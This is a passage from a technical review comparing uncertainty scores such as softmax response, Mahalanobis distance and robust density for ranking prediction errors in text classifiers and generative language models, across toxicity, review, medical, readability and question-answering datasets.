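Density did worse than softmax in all four columns, and worse than guessing on the driving scenes. SNGP did better than softmax in three columns and tied in the fourth, although Postels and colleagues describe its advantage as consistent. They point out that SNGP is the only feature-based method they tested that takes its uncertainty from the predicted class probabilities. Density and SNGP both use normalization, so the difference between their results more likely comes from the score. Postels and colleagues' explanation is that features contain information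 about the input that is irrelevant to whether the label is right. This agrees with the earlier illustration, in which hundreds of irrelevant directions outweighed the one that separated the classes.

They also varied the strength of the regularization, using handwritten digits at different angles. Stronger regularization did not consistently produce better rankings, as it should have if preserving distance were what improves them. The correlation between regularization strength and ranking quality was −0.30 for DDU and 0.58 for SNGP, which both use spectral normalization, and −0.83 for DUQ, which penalizes gradients to preserve distance. Only a method that trains the network to reconstruct its input showed a clear positive relationship (0.76). They suggest that ordinary distance between images is not meaningful enough to be worth preserving, an objection that applies equally to distances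 between word vectors.

More recent work has not settled the matter for text. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still describes spectral normalization as making features approximately distance-preserving. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) tested the technique on a small image network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes. With disagreement within an ensemble as the score, adding normalization and a residual connection raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.544 to 0.628. A score that does not use the labels remained worse than chance on the same images. These results fit the theory that normalization needs residual connections to prevent collapse, but the experiment measured OOD detection, not the ranking of errors.

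Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, compared the uncertainty estimates of 17 methods with the correct uncertainty instead of relying on detection tasks. They could calculate the correct uncertainty because they combined real tabular data with artificial target values. SNGP was one of the two methods that came closest. However, the targets were numbers, and SNGP's overall result does not show what normalization contributes.

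An experiment on text could test whether preserved distances explain the gain by comparing a plain classifier with one that uses spectral normalization and one that uses weight decay, which keeps weights small without trying to preserve distances. If weight decay helped as much as normalization, preserved distances would be an unlikely explanation. All three networks would need the same learning rate, number of training passes and tuning effort, and the experiment would need enough test errors to detect a difference as small as the one in the 2022 study.

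## Whether the pattern holds across tasks, languages and domains

In the 2022 experiments, distance scores ranked errors better than softmax response on three small two-label tasks. Many real tasks have more labels, vaguer labels or far more training data. Several of the same researchers studied such tasks in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023). They argue that density scores mostly measure epistemic uncertainty and therefore do badly where labels are ambiguous. Their results support this on some tasks and contradict it on others.

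### Eight tasks with ambiguous labels

Five of the eight tasks concern toxic language. ParaDetox, ToxiGen and Jigsaw label text as neutral or toxic, while Twitter and ImplicitHate have one label for neutral posts and two for different kinds of objectionable post. The other three tasks are sorting posts from 20 newsgroups by topic, rating sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale (SST-5), and rating Amazon reviews of sports and outdoor products on a similar scale.

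The researchers fine-tuned ELECTRA and BERT with five random seeds per task. They applied spectral normalization to one layer of every classifier, so the results can't show what normalization contributes. The softmax scores also come from these normalized networks, which may put softmax at a disadvantage, since it did much worse with normalization on CoLA in 2022.

The study compared softmax response with the Mahalanobis distance, DDU's class-wise density and *robust density estimation*. The robust method first compresses the features into fewer directions with kernel principal component analysis, which can follow curved patterns. For each class, it then looks for the subset of training texts whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, roughly the most compact core of the class. It estimates the spread of the class from that core, so a few odd or mislabelled texts cannot inflate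 the estimate.

The table gives the risk-coverage areas for ELECTRA. They are sums over the test set, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Softmax response | Distance | Class-wise density | Robust density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.17 | 11.82 | 15.30 | 9.04 |
| ToxiGen | 70.97 | 66.24 | 76.29 | 63.22 |
| Jigsaw | 112 | 101 | 171 | 93 |
| Twitter | 887 | 913 | 915 | 1,066 |
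| ImplicitHate | 380 | 386 | 386 | 392 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 433 | 436 | 398 | 432 |
| SST-5 | 446 | 459 | 448 | 451 |
| Amazon | 3,529 | 4,693 | 4,711 | 5,759 |

Distance and softmax response differ clearly only on ParaDetox and Amazon. The area for distance is less than half that for softmax response on ParaDetox, but a third larger on Amazon. On the other datasets, the two scores differ by no more than about two standard errors. With BERT, distance also has the smaller area on ParaDetox (10.39, against 21.83 for softmax response) and the larger area on Amazon (5,097, against 4,050).

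Distance detects many of the errors on Amazon, but softmax response places them much earlier in the ranking. For comparison, a random ranking of the 29,600 test reviews would have an area of about 7,800 at ELECTRA's validation accuracy of 73.6%.

### One covariance matrix per class

Vazhentsev and colleagues call robust density a hard baseline to beat. They suggest that using a separate covariance matrix for each class makes the method suitable for identifying class boundaries.

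An example with one feature shows how this could work. Suppose the alarm class has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the calendar class has its centre at 10 and a standard deviation of 3. If the classes are equally common, their pooled variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. With this shared variance, a text at 3 has a squared distance of 9/5 = 1.8 from the alarm centre and looks ordinary. With separate variances, its squared distance is 9 from the alarm centre and 49/9, or about 5.4, from the calendar centre, so it stands out from both classes. The shared variance hid this by overstating the spread of the alarm class.

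Separate covariance matrices can't fully explain the method's good results, since DDU also fits one per class. On Jigsaw, class-wise density did far worse than softmax response, while robust density did better. With BERT, the area for class-wise density was 224, three times that of softmax response, and its standard deviation across seeds was 73. This variation suggests that the covariance estimates were unstable. Dropping directions and ignoring outliers may therefore matter more than using separate matrices. The geometry described earlier also supports dropping irrelevant directions.

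The robust method also has the largest losses of any score in the table. Its area is 20% higher than softmax response's on Twitter and 63% higher on Amazon. With BERT, the losses are 15% and 56%. A method that reliably found class boundaries should have done well on product reviews, where many errors are presumably between neighbouring grades.

### Two scores that catch different errors

Vazhentsev and colleagues propose a *hybrid score* that converts softmax response and distance into ranks. It uses the softmax rank for texts close to the training data and a weighted average of both ranks for the rest, with the weight chosen on validation data. On 20 Newsgroups with ELECTRA, softmax response and distance had almost the same area (433 and 436), but the hybrid reduced it to 383. Combining the two scores could not have helped this much if both had ranked the same errors highly.

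Softmax response and distance can disagree on individual texts. The ParaDetox classifier correctly labelled "He was really scared" as neutral. Only 1% of the test texts had a lower softmax response, but 62% had a smaller distance. For a coarse remark about voting for the Greens, which the classifier correctly labelled as toxic, the figures were 90% and 14%. In Jigsaw, an insult calling someone a moron is labelled "neutral", which looks like an annotation mistake. The classifier's prediction of "toxic" therefore counted as an error. The prediction was among the 7% most uncertain by softmax response, but the text was familiar by distance.

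On Amazon, the hybrid only matched softmax response (3,551 against 3,529). In the run with plotted settings, the softmax rank had a weight of 0.9, so distance had already added little on the validation reviews.

SelectiveNet, a network with an extra output trained to decide when to abstain, also did not beat softmax response on any of the three datasets for which the researchers report its results.

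### Ambiguity or shift

The paper suggests that density scores do poorly on datasets such as Amazon and Twitter because most errors there come from ambiguous texts, not unfamiliar ones. Twitter offers the best test of this explanation, because the researchers built its test set from tweets on which annotators disagreed strongly. Softmax response beat all three density scores on these tweets with both models, as the explanation predicts.

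SST-5 fits the pattern less well. Like Amazon, it has five grades with no sharp boundaries between them, and ELECTRA classified only 58.5% of the validation sentences correctly. Yet the distance score trailed softmax response by only 3% with ELECTRA and beat it by 7% with BERT.

Later, the paper offers a different explanation for why the hybrid helps little on some datasets. According to this explanation, the test texts in those datasets differ from the training texts, so errors come mainly from unfamiliar text, which density scores handle well. The researchers measured this difference by training a logistic regression to tell training texts from test texts by their ELECTRA features and reporting its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The hybrid's gains tended to be smaller where this score was higher (a rank correlation of about 0.8 in magnitude).

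Amazon has the highest shift score, 0.75. If unfamiliar reviews caused most errors there, distance should have done better, but it did a third worse. ParaDetox scores 0.02, which suggests almost no shift, yet distance had its largest advantage there. In one place the paper attributes the Amazon errors to ambiguity, and in another to unfamiliar text.

The measure itself may reflect the sizes of the two sets. A logistic regression that learns nothing useful will tend to guess the larger set every time. If the positive class is "test", guessing "training" throughout gives an F1 of 0. Guessing "test" throughout gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the test set's share $p$ of all texts, so

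$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The table applies this to the sizes after subsampling.

| Dataset | Training texts | Test texts | Reported F1 | F1 from always guessing the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 9,000 | 900 | 0.00 | 0 |
| SST-5 | 8,500 | 1,100 | 0.00 | 0 |
| ParaDetox | 7,900 | 3,950 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 11,300 | 7,500 | 0.08 | 0 |
| ImplicitHate | 2,150 | 2,150 | 0.66 | 0 or 0.67 |
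| Jigsaw | 16,000 | 16,000 | 0.69 | 0 or 0.67 |
| Amazon | 20,700 | 29,600 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The match is close, although the paper does not state which set counts as positive or whether the researchers balanced the sets first. With sets of equal size, either constant guess is possible, and random guessing would give 0.5, so ImplicitHate and Jigsaw may involve some real difference. Even then, the difference may not be in the texts, because fine-tuning arranges the features of the training texts, and new texts from the same source can land in slightly different places. A two-dimensional map of the features does show regions of the ImplicitHate and Twitter test sets that the training texts don't cover. For Amazon, the 0.75 is almost the only evidence of shift.

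### How long the classifiers trained

Another possible explanation is training length, which the researchers chose separately for each model and dataset by validation accuracy. The table compares the number of passes through the training data with the change in area when distance replaces softmax response. A negative change means distance did better.

| Dataset | ELECTRA, passes | ELECTRA, change | BERT, passes | BERT, change |
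|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 10 | −56% | 7 | −52% |
| ToxiGen | 3 | −7% | 2 | −2% |
| Jigsaw | 13 | −10% | 3 | +29% |
| Twitter | 4 | +3% | 6 | +4% |
| ImplicitHate | 15 | +2% | 9 | −3% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 12 | +1% | 9 | −6% |
| SST-5 | 4 | +3% | 15 | −7% |
| Amazon | 2 | +33% | 3 | +26% |

Among the eight classifiers trained for seven passes or more, distance had a lower area than softmax response in six and was within 2% of it in the other two. Among the eight trained for six passes or fewer, softmax response had the lower area in all but the two ToxiGen classifiers.

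Results on Jigsaw and SST-5 suggest that softmax response varies more between models than distance does. On Jigsaw, BERT and ELECTRA were almost equally accurate on validation data, but BERT trained for 3 passes and ELECTRA for 13. The softmax area was 73 for BERT and 112 for ELECTRA, while the distance areas were much closer (94 and 101). On SST-5, where BERT trained for longer, the softmax area was 495 for BERT and 446 for ELECTRA, while the distance areas were nearly equal (461 and 459).

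Long training tends to push class probabilities towards 0 and 1, even for wrong predictions. The plain ELECTRA classifiers of 2022 were also trained for a long time on MRPC and CoLA, which may partly explain why distance scores did better there. The evidence is only a correlation across 16 classifiers that also differ in model, learning rate and batch size. A simple test would be to score one classifier after each pass through the training data.

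### Difficult sentences in several languages

The most direct evidence on a change of language or source comes from Khallaf and Sharoff's *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026). They fine-tuned multilingual BERT to label sentences as simple (suitable for learners up to an intermediate level) or complex (advanced). The training data, ReadMe++, has about 6,200 graded texts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. They trained each classifier on four fifths of the texts and used it to label the remaining fifth.

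On these familiar texts, distance ranked errors slightly better than softmax response. Its AUROC was 0.67 against 0.64 in Arabic, 0.72 against 0.70 in English and 0.75 against 0.65 in Russian. Khallaf and Sharoff call distance the most reliable and consistent choice across languages and measures.

Distance lost this advantage when judged by how much rejecting a few predictions improved macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Rejecting the 5% most uncertain predictions in English raised macro F1 by 1.9 percentage points with softmax response and 1.4 with distance. The gains were 2.1 and 1.9 points in French, and about 1.5 for both in Arabic. The two measures can favour different uncertainty scores because AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while the gain from rejecting 5% depends only on which predictions are ranked most uncertain.

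The researchers then applied the same classifiers to texts from other sources. Four of the sets in the table pair articles from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children and other readers who want easy text, with the corresponding Wikipedia articles. The fifth contains Spanish news in original and simplified versions. The training data included English and French but not Spanish or Catalan. On average, macro F1 fell from 0.83 on the original source to 0.68 on the encyclopedias and 0.67 on the news.

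The table shows the percentage-point change in macro F1 after rejecting 15% of predictions. *Isolation forest* splits the feature space at random and treats a text as unusual if a few splits are enough to isolate it.

| Test texts | Softmax response | Dropout | Mahalanobis distance | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English encyclopedias | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| French encyclopedias | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
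| Spanish encyclopedias | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Catalan encyclopedias | −0.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Spanish news | −0.2 | 2.8 | −3.1 | −0.3 |

Rejecting predictions by distance lowered macro F1 on the Spanish news, but with only 334 sentences, this result varied by about 8 points between classifiers. In English and French, where only the source had changed, distance raised macro F1 about half as much as softmax response did. In Catalan, distance did better than softmax response, which slightly reduced macro F1. Both single-pass scores were therefore unreliable on new text, and Khallaf and Sharoff recommend dropout for such conditions. Dropout's repeated passes made it about 13 times slower than softmax response and almost 4 times slower than distance.

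Some scores were little better than random at picking out errors on new text. The classifier got about 27% of the English encyclopedia texts wrong, so about 27% of randomly rejected predictions would be errors. Of the 15% of predictions that distance rejected, 37% were wrong, compared with 44% for softmax response and 53% for dropout. The share was 28% for *local outlier factor*, which compares the density around a text with the density around its neighbours.

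### Spotting shifted text and finding the errors in it

These results don't conflict with distance's success at detecting unsupported requests, because OOD detection compares new texts with familiar ones, while ranking errors within the encyclopedia articles compares new texts with each other.

Suppose familiar texts have squared distances that average 768 with a standard deviation of 39, as in the earlier illustration, and a change of source adds 200 to the distance of every new text. Nearly all new texts then score higher than nearly all familiar ones, so the AUROC for OOD detection is above 0.99. But the new texts keep the same order among themselves. If correct and incorrect predictions on them had the same distribution of distances before the shift, the AUROC for finding errors among them is still 0.5.

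When familiar and new texts are evaluated together, a distance score can detect errors better than chance just by separating the two groups, if the new texts contain more errors. Suppose 500 familiar texts include 50 errors and 500 new texts include 150. If the score ranks every new text above every familiar one but cannot find the errors within either group, its AUROC for errors across all 1,000 texts is about 0.66. Khallaf and Sharoff evaluated the new sources on their own, so their results don't include this advantage.

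Real shifts also affect some texts more than others, which can make a distance score misleading. Khallaf and Sharoff examined the most uncertain errors and found texts with many clauses, dense punctuation or unusual vocabulary, and texts on subjects missing from the training data, such as health and politics. Some of these properties make a sentence hard to read, but an unfamiliar subject does not necessarily do so, and a simple sentence about medicine may have a large distance because of its topic and still get the right label.

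With unsupported requests, by contrast, every text that distance spots is also an error, because no available label fits.

*Know When to Abstain* (2025) proposes a distance score that could be less sensitive to a general shift. It fits one set of class centres $\mu_i^c$ and a covariance $\Sigma^c$ to texts or images that the classifier got right, and another set, $\mu_i^w$ and $\Sigma^w$, to those it got wrong. Its confidence score is the difference between the squared distances to the nearest centre in each set:

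$$s(x) = d^2(x;\, \mu^w, \Sigma^w) - d^2(x;\, \mu^c, \Sigma^c)$$

If a change of source adds 200 to both distances, their difference stays the same. The paper proves that the score ranks errors optimally if the features of both groups follow the assumed Gaussian distributions. The method needs enough wrong predictions to estimate the second set, and these may be hard to collect from a classifier that makes few errors.

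Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, instead builds two measures into the softmax function: distance from the training data, and how many similar training examples the model classifies correctly. He reports that this makes selective classification with pretrained language models more robust to distribution shift than softmax-based calibration methods do, and that it remains informative on familiar text. Schmaltz proposed the method and works for Reexpress AI, so independent comparisons with plain Mahalanobis distance would be useful.

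### Known and unknown classes in one stream

Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, tested a stream that mixes unfamiliar texts with familiar ones that the system can get wrong. Their system assigns each text to a known class or rejects it as unknown. It can accept an unknown text, reject a known one or pick the wrong class, and a good uncertainty score should flag all three errors.

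The researchers compared two uncertainty scores, one based on the positions of the known classes and the other on the text alone. The first is high near a boundary between classes or near the threshold for rejecting a text. The second comes from an extra network that predicts how precisely the system can place the text in feature space. They measured how much each score improved F1 as the system discarded uncertain texts, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The results below are for a threshold set to accept 30% of unknown texts.

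| Dataset | Positions of classes | Text alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News topics | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| CLINC150 intents | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

The score based on the text alone was nearly useless for predicting errors on news topics, but it was the better of the two scores for intents. Neither score is a Mahalanobis distance, and the system judged news articles in groups of five, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the kind of information that best predicted errors changed with the task, even within one system.

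### Medical records

The widest range of dataset sizes comes from medicine. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, compared scores on hospital records, outpatient notes and texts by people assessed for depression or anxiety. They rescaled the area under the risk-coverage curve so that a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, and counted only the first half of the rejections. For hospital codes, where one record can have several labels, they did the same with an F1 curve.

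| Task | Records | Softmax response | Distance | Robust density | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of the patient | 260,000 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Outpatient diagnosis, 363 classes | 9 million | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Hospital codes, 50 labels | 115,000 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.15 | −0.23 |
| Depression, essays | 557 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Depression, social media | 224 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
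| Anxiety, letters | 202 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Anxiety, picture descriptions | 190 | −0.29 | 0.11 | −0.06 | −0.28 |
| Anxiety, comments on the pandemic | 413 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Distance did no better than chance on the outpatient notes, while softmax response worked well. The researchers trained only one model on this dataset and fitted the density scores to a sample of 300,000 notes. That is about 830 notes per diagnosis, which may be too few to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each diagnosis but should be ample for the single matrix that the Mahalanobis distance needs. A more likely reason for the poor result is that many of the 363 diagnoses have similar symptoms, so errors fall between classes in regions with many notes.

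On the depression essays, distance did badly but robust density matched softmax response, so the problem was the shared covariance or the number of directions rather than density itself. On the four smallest mental-health datasets, the results for softmax response and distance varied by 0.10 to 0.19 between runs, and most are hard to tell from chance. On the picture descriptions, softmax response ranked errors as *less* uncertain than correct predictions, and distance did slightly better than random.

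Dropout was strong on the first two tasks and was the most dependable method for sentence difficulty under distribution shift, but it was worse than random on the hospital codes. No single-network score in these studies was reliable on every task.

In these studies, dataset size does not consistently predict whether softmax response or distance performs better. More training data should reduce epistemic uncertainty, which might favor softmax response on large datasets and distance on small ones. The results on Amazon, the outpatient notes and the small tasks of 2022 fit this pattern. But the two methods performed about equally on 260,000 hospital records, and softmax response performed much better on 557 essays. The number of labels, their overlap and the length of training vary along with dataset size, and none of these studies isolates their effects.

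The table compares how well softmax response and Mahalanobis distance rank errors. "Unclear" means the difference was small relative to the variation between runs. For the medical tasks, the size is that of the whole dataset, including test records.

| Task | Training texts | Kind of test | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, sentiment, grammar (2022) | 3,700–8,600 | Same source | Distance |
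| Toxicity, ParaDetox | 7,900 | Same source | Distance |
| Toxicity, ToxiGen | 9,000 | Same source | Unclear |
| Toxicity, Jigsaw | 16,000 | Same source | Unclear with ELECTRA, softmax with BERT |
| Toxicity, Twitter | under 24,800 | Tweets that divided annotators | Softmax, narrowly |
| Toxicity, ImplicitHate | 2,150 | Same source | Unclear |
| Topic, 20 Newsgroups | 11,300 | Same source | Unclear |
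| Film review grades, SST-5 | 8,500 | Same source | Softmax with ELECTRA, distance with BERT |
| Product review grades, Amazon | 20,700 | Same source, possibly shifted | Softmax |
| Sentence difficulty, five languages | about 5,000 | Same source | Distance by AUROC, about level after 5% rejection |
| Sentence difficulty, English and French | about 5,000 | New source | Softmax |
| Sentence difficulty, Catalan | about 5,000 | New source and language | Distance |
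| Sentence difficulty, Spanish | about 5,000 | New source and language | Unclear |
| Death of the patient | 260,000 in all | Same source | Unclear |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 9 million in all | Same source | Softmax |
| Hospital codes | 115,000 in all | Same source | Unclear |
| Depression, essays | 557 in all | Same source | Softmax |
| Anxiety, picture descriptions | 190 in all | Same source | Distance, barely above chance |
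| Three other mental-health tasks | 202–413 in all | Same source | Unclear |

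## Whether the same split appears in models that generate text

A classifier makes one choice from a fixed list, whereas a model that answers questions, translates or summarizes writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) after another. At each step it computes new probabilities over its whole vocabulary. The nearest counterpart of softmax response uses the *sequence probability*, the product of the probabilities of all $T$ tokens in the output $y$:

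$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the tokens written before step $t$. If every token has a probability of 90%, an answer of five tokens gets 59% and one of twenty tokens gets 12%, so long answers look more doubtful. *Perplexity* uses the average log probability per token instead, so it is 1.11 in both cases. Both measures estimate the chance of an error less directly than softmax response does because, as Kang and colleagues point out, several responses can be equally valid. A model that divides its probability evenly between "at six" and "at 6 pm" gives each at most 50%, though both may be right.

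Density scores change more, because models that generate text have no class centres. The usual substitute is a single Gaussian fitted to all texts, which would make the midpoint in the earlier two-class example look the most familiar. *Rainproof* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) plotted the features of a translation model and found several clusters, which a single Gaussian describes badly.

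A wrong answer can also look ordinary. A question about the date of a famous battle is ordinary, and the wrong year may have nearly the same features as the right one.

### Unfamiliar articles and poor summaries

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested both detection of unfamiliar text and missed errors on familiar text in one summarization model. They fine-tuned the transformer PEGASUS on BBC news articles and gave it texts from other sources. Their relative distance is the usual distance minus the distance to a centre fitted on general web text. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing the other texts from BBC articles using the features or probabilities of the model's summaries.

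| Source of the texts | Perplexity | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.958 |
| 38 news publications | 0.665 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.998 |

The model was more confident about CNN and Daily Mail articles than about familiar BBC articles. One of its failures was to summarize CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

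The researchers then paid people to rate summaries from one to five and measured how well each score's ranking agreed with the ratings. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Score | BBC articles only | Four sources together |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance of the article | 0.015 | 0.336 |
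| Relative distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Ranks of perplexity and summary distance added | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Distance barely predicts the quality of summaries of BBC articles. With 100 ratings, chance would typically produce correlations of about 0.07. When the sources are mixed, distance predicts quality better than perplexity does, probably in large part because it separates BBC articles from texts that the model summarizes worse. This is the clearest case of the split in a model that generates text, though it rests on few ratings.

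The split was weaker in translation from English to French. On familiar sentences, perplexity had a correlation of 0.309 with an automatic measure of quality, compared with 0.147 and 0.086 for the two distances. Perplexity also had the highest correlation when the sources were mixed (0.286, against 0.195 and 0.170). Legal texts show why detecting new sources may not help in translation. The relative distance of the input made them look more familiar than the in-domain test sentences, with an AUROC of 0.389. This is a failure of OOD detection, but the model translated the legal texts better than those from any other source, so there was little reason to reject them.

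The finding about unfamiliar input holds across several tasks and models. *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* (Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on translation, summarization and question answering with three transformers. The unfamiliar inputs included shuffled words, texts from other domains and texts in other languages. Mahalanobis distance beat ensembles and probability scores in most settings. In one of the two translation experiments, most ensemble scores did worse than guessing when a model trained to translate English received French, while distance still detected the French.

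### Benchmarks on ordinary questions

For large language models that answer questions in familiar formats, density scores have done badly. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) compared uncertainty scores for Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B on four question-answering datasets, two translation datasets and one summarization dataset. The *prediction rejection ratio* measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a system rejects the most uncertain ones. As with the rescaled areas for medical records, 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

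| Length of answer in characters | Sequence probability | Distance | Relative distance | Robust density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.12 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | −0.48 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | −0.14 | 0.14 | −0.11 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | −0.23 | 0.12 | −0.22 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | −0.18 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.09 |

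Sequence probability is ahead in every row, but its lead shrinks as answers get longer. A hybrid of distance and probability did well on question answering, but it scored 0.63 on the shortest answers, below probability alone.

The benchmark fitted its density scores to 1,000 examples per dataset, fewer than Mistral 7B's 4,096 features. As with the class-wise matrices for CLINC150, a covariance matrix estimated from so few examples can't be inverted without some fix. This may have worsened the results for plain distance. But robust density avoids the problem by compressing the features first, and its results were also close to zero.

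*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with similar results, compared 46 scores across three models and four tasks: answering from supplied documents, short factual questions, long factual answers, and refusing questions about things that do not exist. Distance and relative distance each came among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, and robust density in 7. Because distance had only two exceptions, it was among the worst for at least one model on every task, including the questions about invented things, where an unfamiliarity score might have seemed most useful.

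Agnimo and colleagues suggest that density measures how typical an answer is, and that false answers can be typical because they come from the same model as true ones. They add that the choice of layer and reference texts may matter.

Probability was not dependable either. For answers based on supplied documents, sequence probability was among the best scores with Mistral 7B, but with Llama 2 13B the best signal was the number of tokens in the answer, with an AUROC of 0.75. Unsupported statements appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of answers and 85% of the longest fifth. So the claim that probability finds errors on familiar input fits the short factual answers better than long answers that must stay faithful to a document.

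### A distance for every token and layer

These benchmarks averaged the features of all tokens first and then measured one distance. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) instead measured a distance for each token and then averaged the distances. The two methods can give different results. Suppose a single feature has centre 0 and variance 1, and an answer has two tokens at 3 and −3. Their average is at the centre, so its distance is 0, but the average of the two squared distances is 9.

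The method starts from a set of prompts and model answers whose quality is known. At each layer $l$, it fits a centre $\mu_l$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_l$ to the tokens of the good answers only. For the question-answering sets with short or checkable answers, a good answer is an exact match. For the others, it is one with a score above 0.3 from AlignScore, a trained model that estimates whether one text supports another. The average distance of a new answer with $T$ tokens is

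$$D_l(y) = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(h_l(y_t)-\mu_l\big)^\top\Sigma_l^{-1}\big(h_l(y_t)-\mu_l\big)$$

This gives one number per layer, or 32 for Llama 3.1 8B. The numbers are highly correlated, which can make a regression overfit, so the method reduces them to ten principal components. A linear regression then predicts answer quality from these components. The fullest version also takes the sequence probability as an input.

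Unlike an average over layers, the regression can subtract one layer's distance from another's. Suppose an unusual topic increases the distances at layers 12 and 28 equally, while an error increases only the distance at layer 12. Subtracting the layer 28 distance from the layer 12 distance then cancels the effect of the topic and leaves the effect of the error. The method fits the centres on one part of the data and learns the regression weights on another, then refits the centres on all the data.

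The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets. Distances of averaged features again had rejection ratios near or below zero in most cases. The exception was school mathematics, where they still trailed sequence probability. Averaged token distances did better than distances of averaged features on every dataset they compared except SamSum, usually with features from the middle layers.

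The table gives the rejection ratio for Llama 3.1 8B. The trained scores use relative distance, which on average ranked better than plain distance. The quality measure is accuracy in the last two rows and AlignScore in the rest.

| Dataset | Sequence probability | Trained distance | Trained distance with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, summaries of news | −0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| SamSum, summaries of chats | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
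| CNN/Daily Mail, summaries of news | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| PubMedQA, biomedical research | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| MedQUAD, medical questions | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| CoQA, questions about a passage | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| SciQ, science questions | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
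| MMLU, multiple choice | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

With both Llama and Gemma, trained distance does worse than sequence probability on the three sets with short free-form answers (CoQA, SciQ and TriviaQA), but better on MedQUAD, PubMedQA, mathematics and two of the three summarization sets. The jump on MMLU may be due more to Llama than to distance, since Gemma's sequence probability reached 0.78 there without any training.

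The combination is also fast, adding about 8% to the time needed to generate an answer, while methods that sample five more answers add at least 315%.

### What the labels contribute

The method uses labels twice, first to select good answers as references and then to fit the regression. The selection changes the meaning of the score, because distance from the tokens of good answers measures resemblance to correct output, whereas the density scores for classifiers mostly measured resemblance to all training texts. Without this selection, the averaged token distance performed worse by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. Much of the untrained score's apparent ability to detect errors on those datasets therefore came from labels.

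The filter mattered less once the regression was applied. Setting the filter's AlignScore threshold anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8 had little effect on most datasets, even though a threshold of 0.1 admits wrong answers. This fits the idea that the regression can recover much of what the filter provides.

The regression seems to add less than its elaborate design suggests. Trained distance often matched or beat the best single layer, which is useful because a developer doesn't know in advance which layer is best. But a plain average over the tokens at the right layer already ranks errors fairly well once good answers define the centre. For most datasets, 200 to 500 labelled answers worked nearly as well as thousands, as one would expect if the distances leave the regression little to learn.

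SAPLMA uses the same kind of labels to train a small neural network directly on features from a middle layer, without computing distances. Trained distance, without sequence probability, beat SAPLMA on 8 of the 11 datasets with Llama but on only 5 with Gemma. Distance may therefore be a helpful summary of the features, but the comparison doesn't show that it adds information the features lack. It would also help to train the same regression on answer length and sequence probability alone, since length was such a strong signal in the 2026 benchmark.

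Tests on unseen tasks are harder to explain by labels. In these tests, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained on 400 examples from each dataset except one, then tested on that one. The last column shows the hybrid score described earlier for classifiers, applied here to sequence probability and trained distance.

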